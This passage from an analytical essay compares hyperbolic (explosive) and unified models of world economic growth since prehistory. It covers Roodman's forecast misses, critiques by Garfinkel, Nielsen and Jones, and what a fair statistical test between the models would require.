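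The next table applies the final estimates to each period since 1700, starting from actual output at the beginning of the period. The last column shows the percentage of the model's forecasts that fell below the actual outcome. A figure near 50 means the median forecast was about right.

| Period | Actual growth of world output, % a year | Middle forecast, % a year | Share of forecasts that were lower, % |
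|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 67 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 99 |
| 1913–1940 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 1940–1950 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 28 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 96 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 93 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 68 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 44 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 35 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 23 |

The biggest miss is 1870–1913, when output grew three times as fast as the middle forecast. The recent misses are less surprising than they look because the forecasts are so wide. For 2010–2019, about two thirds of the forecast distribution lies between 3% and 11% a year, and actual growth was 3.6%. But the gap keeps widening. On the middle path from 2019, growth would have reached about 9% a year by 2026, while the IMF forecasts 3.1% for that year.

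The pattern of the surprises is more damaging to the model than their size. They come in long runs, first mostly high and then steadily lower, whereas if the model were right, a surprise in one period would not help predict the next. Roodman's test for this gives a p-value of 0.007, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

The shocks are also too large for recent history. At 2019's level of output, the fitted model implies that world output typically strays about 10% from its expected level within a year, but in Roodman's series, annual growth has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. Roodman warns that the model may misstate how random history was, because its formula ties the size of the shocks to the speed of growth.

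A unified model could produce these runs of surprises. In the numerical version of Galor and Weil's model, a growing population speeds up progress more strongly once education starts. Growth should therefore rise above the old trend during the takeoff, then fall below it once smaller families break the feedback between population and progress. Roodman agrees that richer models such as Galor and Weil's can better explain both the Industrial Revolution and the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

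Davidson's explanation, that the demographic transition broke the loop, also fits the slow growth at the end of the series. It gets the timing about right for the leading countries, but world growth kept rising until the 1960s, partly because poorer countries were catching up. The Galor–Weil model describes a single economy and leaves out catch-up growth, so it can't fully explain the timing of the slowdown.

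Explosive growth remains possible in theory even with falling fertility, which may break only one part of the feedback loop. Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of Roodman's work accepts that women now have fewer children as living standards rise, but argues that a larger economy could still double faster because it has more capacity to innovate. However, world output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, and growth was slower at the end of that period than at the beginning.

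### Total output or income per person

Which kind of model looks better can depend on the data series used, because growth in world output has accelerated while income per person at the frontier has grown steadily. Davidson gives some weight to both trends. For the near future, Davidson relies more on the steady trend, because the data for it are newer and better, and for the distant future, more on the acceleration.

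The difference between the series matters more because population and income per person have not always moved together. In Roodman's data, population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, while income per person rose by only about 65%. Since then, population has increased 13-fold and income per person 15-fold. A model of total output does not distinguish a doubling of population from a doubling of income per person. A unified model has to fit both, which is a harder test.

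Roodman fit the same equation to world income per person. The estimate of B jumped to 1.7, and the fit was worse. The typical simulated path starting from 10,000 BCE became infinite before 6600 BCE. An equation steep enough to match the last two centuries apparently can't stay flat for the hundred centuries before that. A fit to French incomes, which Roodman used to represent the frontier, had the same problem.

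This failure applies to models with one variable, not to every explosive model. Kremer's extended model, which tracks population and income separately, can produce long stagnation followed by an explosion. Roodman also argues that the equation suits total output better than income per person, because societies reinvest output in the things that produce more of it.

The steady growth at the frontier is harder to explain away. American income per person has doubled about four times since 1870. If growth had risen with income at a B of 0.55, it would have increased almost fivefold, from 2% to more than 9% a year. Roodman suggests that the steady growth might be a temporary departure lasting a century or so, and notes that economists have no simple theory that rules this out. But a temporary departure also needs a cause, and the fall in fertility is an obvious candidate.

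### How much the early data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that we can't tell whether growth accelerated smoothly before the Industrial Revolution. The alternative is a phase transition, in which slow growth gave way to fast growth within a few centuries because some barrier disappeared or a new feedback began. Garfinkel traced the population figures that Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

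Having several datasets doesn't help much, because they share sources. Maddison's population estimates before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023). Roodman and Kremer use the same atlas. Roodman also sets income per person at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and fills in later gaps by assuming that income rose with population, so his output estimates before the year 1 are mostly derived from population estimates.

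Changing one uncertain estimate, the population in the year 1, can remove the acceleration in population growth within the farming age. In Roodman's series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1 and 603 million in 1700. Annual growth doubles from 0.037% in the first period to 0.075% in the second. If there had been 291 million people in the year 1, growth would have been 0.043% in both periods. That is 73% above Roodman's figure, but it is within the uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% that he uses for that date, and it is close to Durand's estimate of 300 million.

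Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700. The plausible values of the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Roodman's estimate for population over the whole series is 0.56, so the last three centuries must provide much of the evidence for strong acceleration.

In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for the year 1 are probably too noisy to show acceleration. But he argued that discarding bad data only returns us to what we believed beforehand. Continuous acceleration with random shocks is simpler than two separate jumps, and growth clearly sped up between 1500 and the 20th century, a period with better data. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. The spread of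 American crops such as maize and potatoes may also have caused some of the rise.

In his comment on the post, Roodman also argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero is enough for an explosion. He added that without a clear description of the errors, every curve fits, because whatever the curve misses can be attributed to error. But Roodman treated the high output of 1820 as evidence against his own model, and concluded that growth may indeed have accelerated in episodes.

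A history of episodic growth would not make future acceleration unlikely. If growth has jumped twice, it could jump again, and Robin Hanson's model of successive exponential eras predicts an even faster era. Roodman said he had seen no simple theory that generates such episodes, but Hansen and Prescott have one that generates a single jump, and Garfinkel cites two-sector models of that kind.

Garfinkel also argues that population size can't fully explain the Industrial Revolution, because Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. Christiano replied that European technology was already exceptional by 1700, though some other participants disputed this. Roodman's model has no regions, so it can't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain rather than China.

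These objections also affect some unified models. Galor and Weil, like Jones, rely on a growing population to speed up technology over thousands of years. If growth was flat and then jumped, their models lose support, as does Kremer's, and Hansen and Prescott's becomes more attractive. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman and Davidson at Open Philanthropy, reads the same evidence more favourably. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he judges the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

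The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, is certain that growth has accelerated but doubts that this makes growth of 30% a year plausible. It is well established that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, but the claim that it rose tenfold depends on a poorly measured starting rate. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. The exchange shows that little can be settled from the historical record without a theory of what drives growth.

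### Stagnation inside a hyperbola

Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Garfinkel. Nielsen argues that the historical data plainly follow a hyperbola and that complicated growth models describe them no better than a two-parameter formula. Nielsen also denies that there was an age of stagnation followed by a takeoff.

The first claim fits the data fairly well through 1870. In Roodman's series, world output was $120 billion in 1000 and $741 billion in 1820. A hyperbola with B = 1 through those two points gives $245 billion for 1500, compared with an estimate of $274 billion, and $1,083 billion for 1870, 4% below the estimate. Total output shows no obvious break around 1820.

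By 1913 the same curve is 35% too low, and it reaches infinity in 1978. A better choice of parameters would delay both problems, but no hyperbola that keeps accelerating can match the roughly constant growth since 1980. Unified models have extra parts to explain this later period.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because Malthusian stagnation refers to income per person rather than total output. In Kremer's simple model, income stays at subsistence while total output follows a perfect hyperbola, so that kind of stagnation should produce a smooth output curve.

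The takeoff shows up when we separate output into population and output per person. Population growth supplied about 87% of the growth in world output between 1500 and 1820 but only 38% between 1870 and 1913, although total output rose smoothly for most of that time.

Nielsen has a point about sudden breaks, because a takeoff doesn't need one. If we draw a second hyperbola through the population estimates for 1000 and 1820 and divide the output curve by it, we get an income per person of $453 a year in 1000, $712 in 1820 and about $2,100 in 1950. The 1950 figure is almost exactly Maddison's, though partly by luck, since both curves are more than a fifth too low by then. Two smooth curves can therefore produce what looks like a long stagnation and a takeoff. This is consistent with Galor and Weil, whose takeoff also comes from gradual changes, but it means that the shape of the income curve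 alone is weak evidence for their explanation.

Nielsen also complains that the complicated models leave the mechanism of growth unexplained. That seems too strong, since the feedback loop between people and ideas is a mechanism, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions provides some independent support for it. A two-parameter hyperbola has no mechanism, so we can't use it to work out when it will stop applying.

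### What a fair contest would need

Economists built unified models after seeing how growth turned out, an advantage that simple comparisons don't account for. When an economist sets a model's parameters to match a fact, as Lagerlöf did with modern income growth, the match isn't evidence for the model. Economists also usually compare these models with the broad shape of history rather than calculating how probable the data would be under each model.

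Extra parameters also count against a model. Christiano explains that a model with more parameters has to spread its probability over more possibilities, so each exact version starts out less probable. Suppose the switch could have come at any of the 35 steps in the world series, and we had no idea which. Each placement would start with a probability of 1/35, so a model that puts the switch in the right place should have to fit the later data at least 35 times better to make up for this.

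The four periods since 1980 show how such a calculation might go. World growth averaged between 3% and 4% a year in each of them. Roodman's estimates give this outcome a probability of about one in 5,000, mostly because they forecast such a wide range of growth rates. A rival model in which growth is steady after the switch, at an unknown rate between 0% and 10%, gives it a probability of about one in ten. The odds in the rival's favor are therefore about 500 to one, or about 14 to one after the penalty for the date of the switch.

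This sketch overstates the rival model's advantage. It begins in 1980 because growth was steady from then on, but a model with steady growth from 1880 would poorly fit the four decades before 1980, when growth ranged from 0.6% to 5%. The rival model also has no random shocks. Most of its advantage comes from the large shocks in Roodman's fit, so an explosive model with smaller shocks might do much better.

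Fixing these problems would require both models to predict population and income per person together and to account explicitly for random shocks and errors in the data. Ideally, the models would share the same equations and differ only in the switch. Economists could then estimate the parameters from data up to, say, 1960 and score the forecasts for later years, without adjusting either model to fit the later data.

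Explosive models have already failed one test of this kind, with von Foerster's 1960 population curve. Galor and Weil's model has hardly been tested this way, because it makes no firm prediction about the eventual rate of population growth.

Roodman compared the hyperbola only with exponential growth, and neither Garfinkel nor Christiano ran a formal test against a unified model. Roodman found only one earlier paper, Kremer's, that used proper statistical methods on data covering such a long period. A test of the two models on world totals would also have only six steps after population growth peaked. Data from individual countries would provide more evidence, because fertility fell at different times in each. If the switch is real, growth at the frontier should have stopped accelerating after birth rates fell in the countries that supplied most of the new ideas, rather than at the same date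 everywhere.
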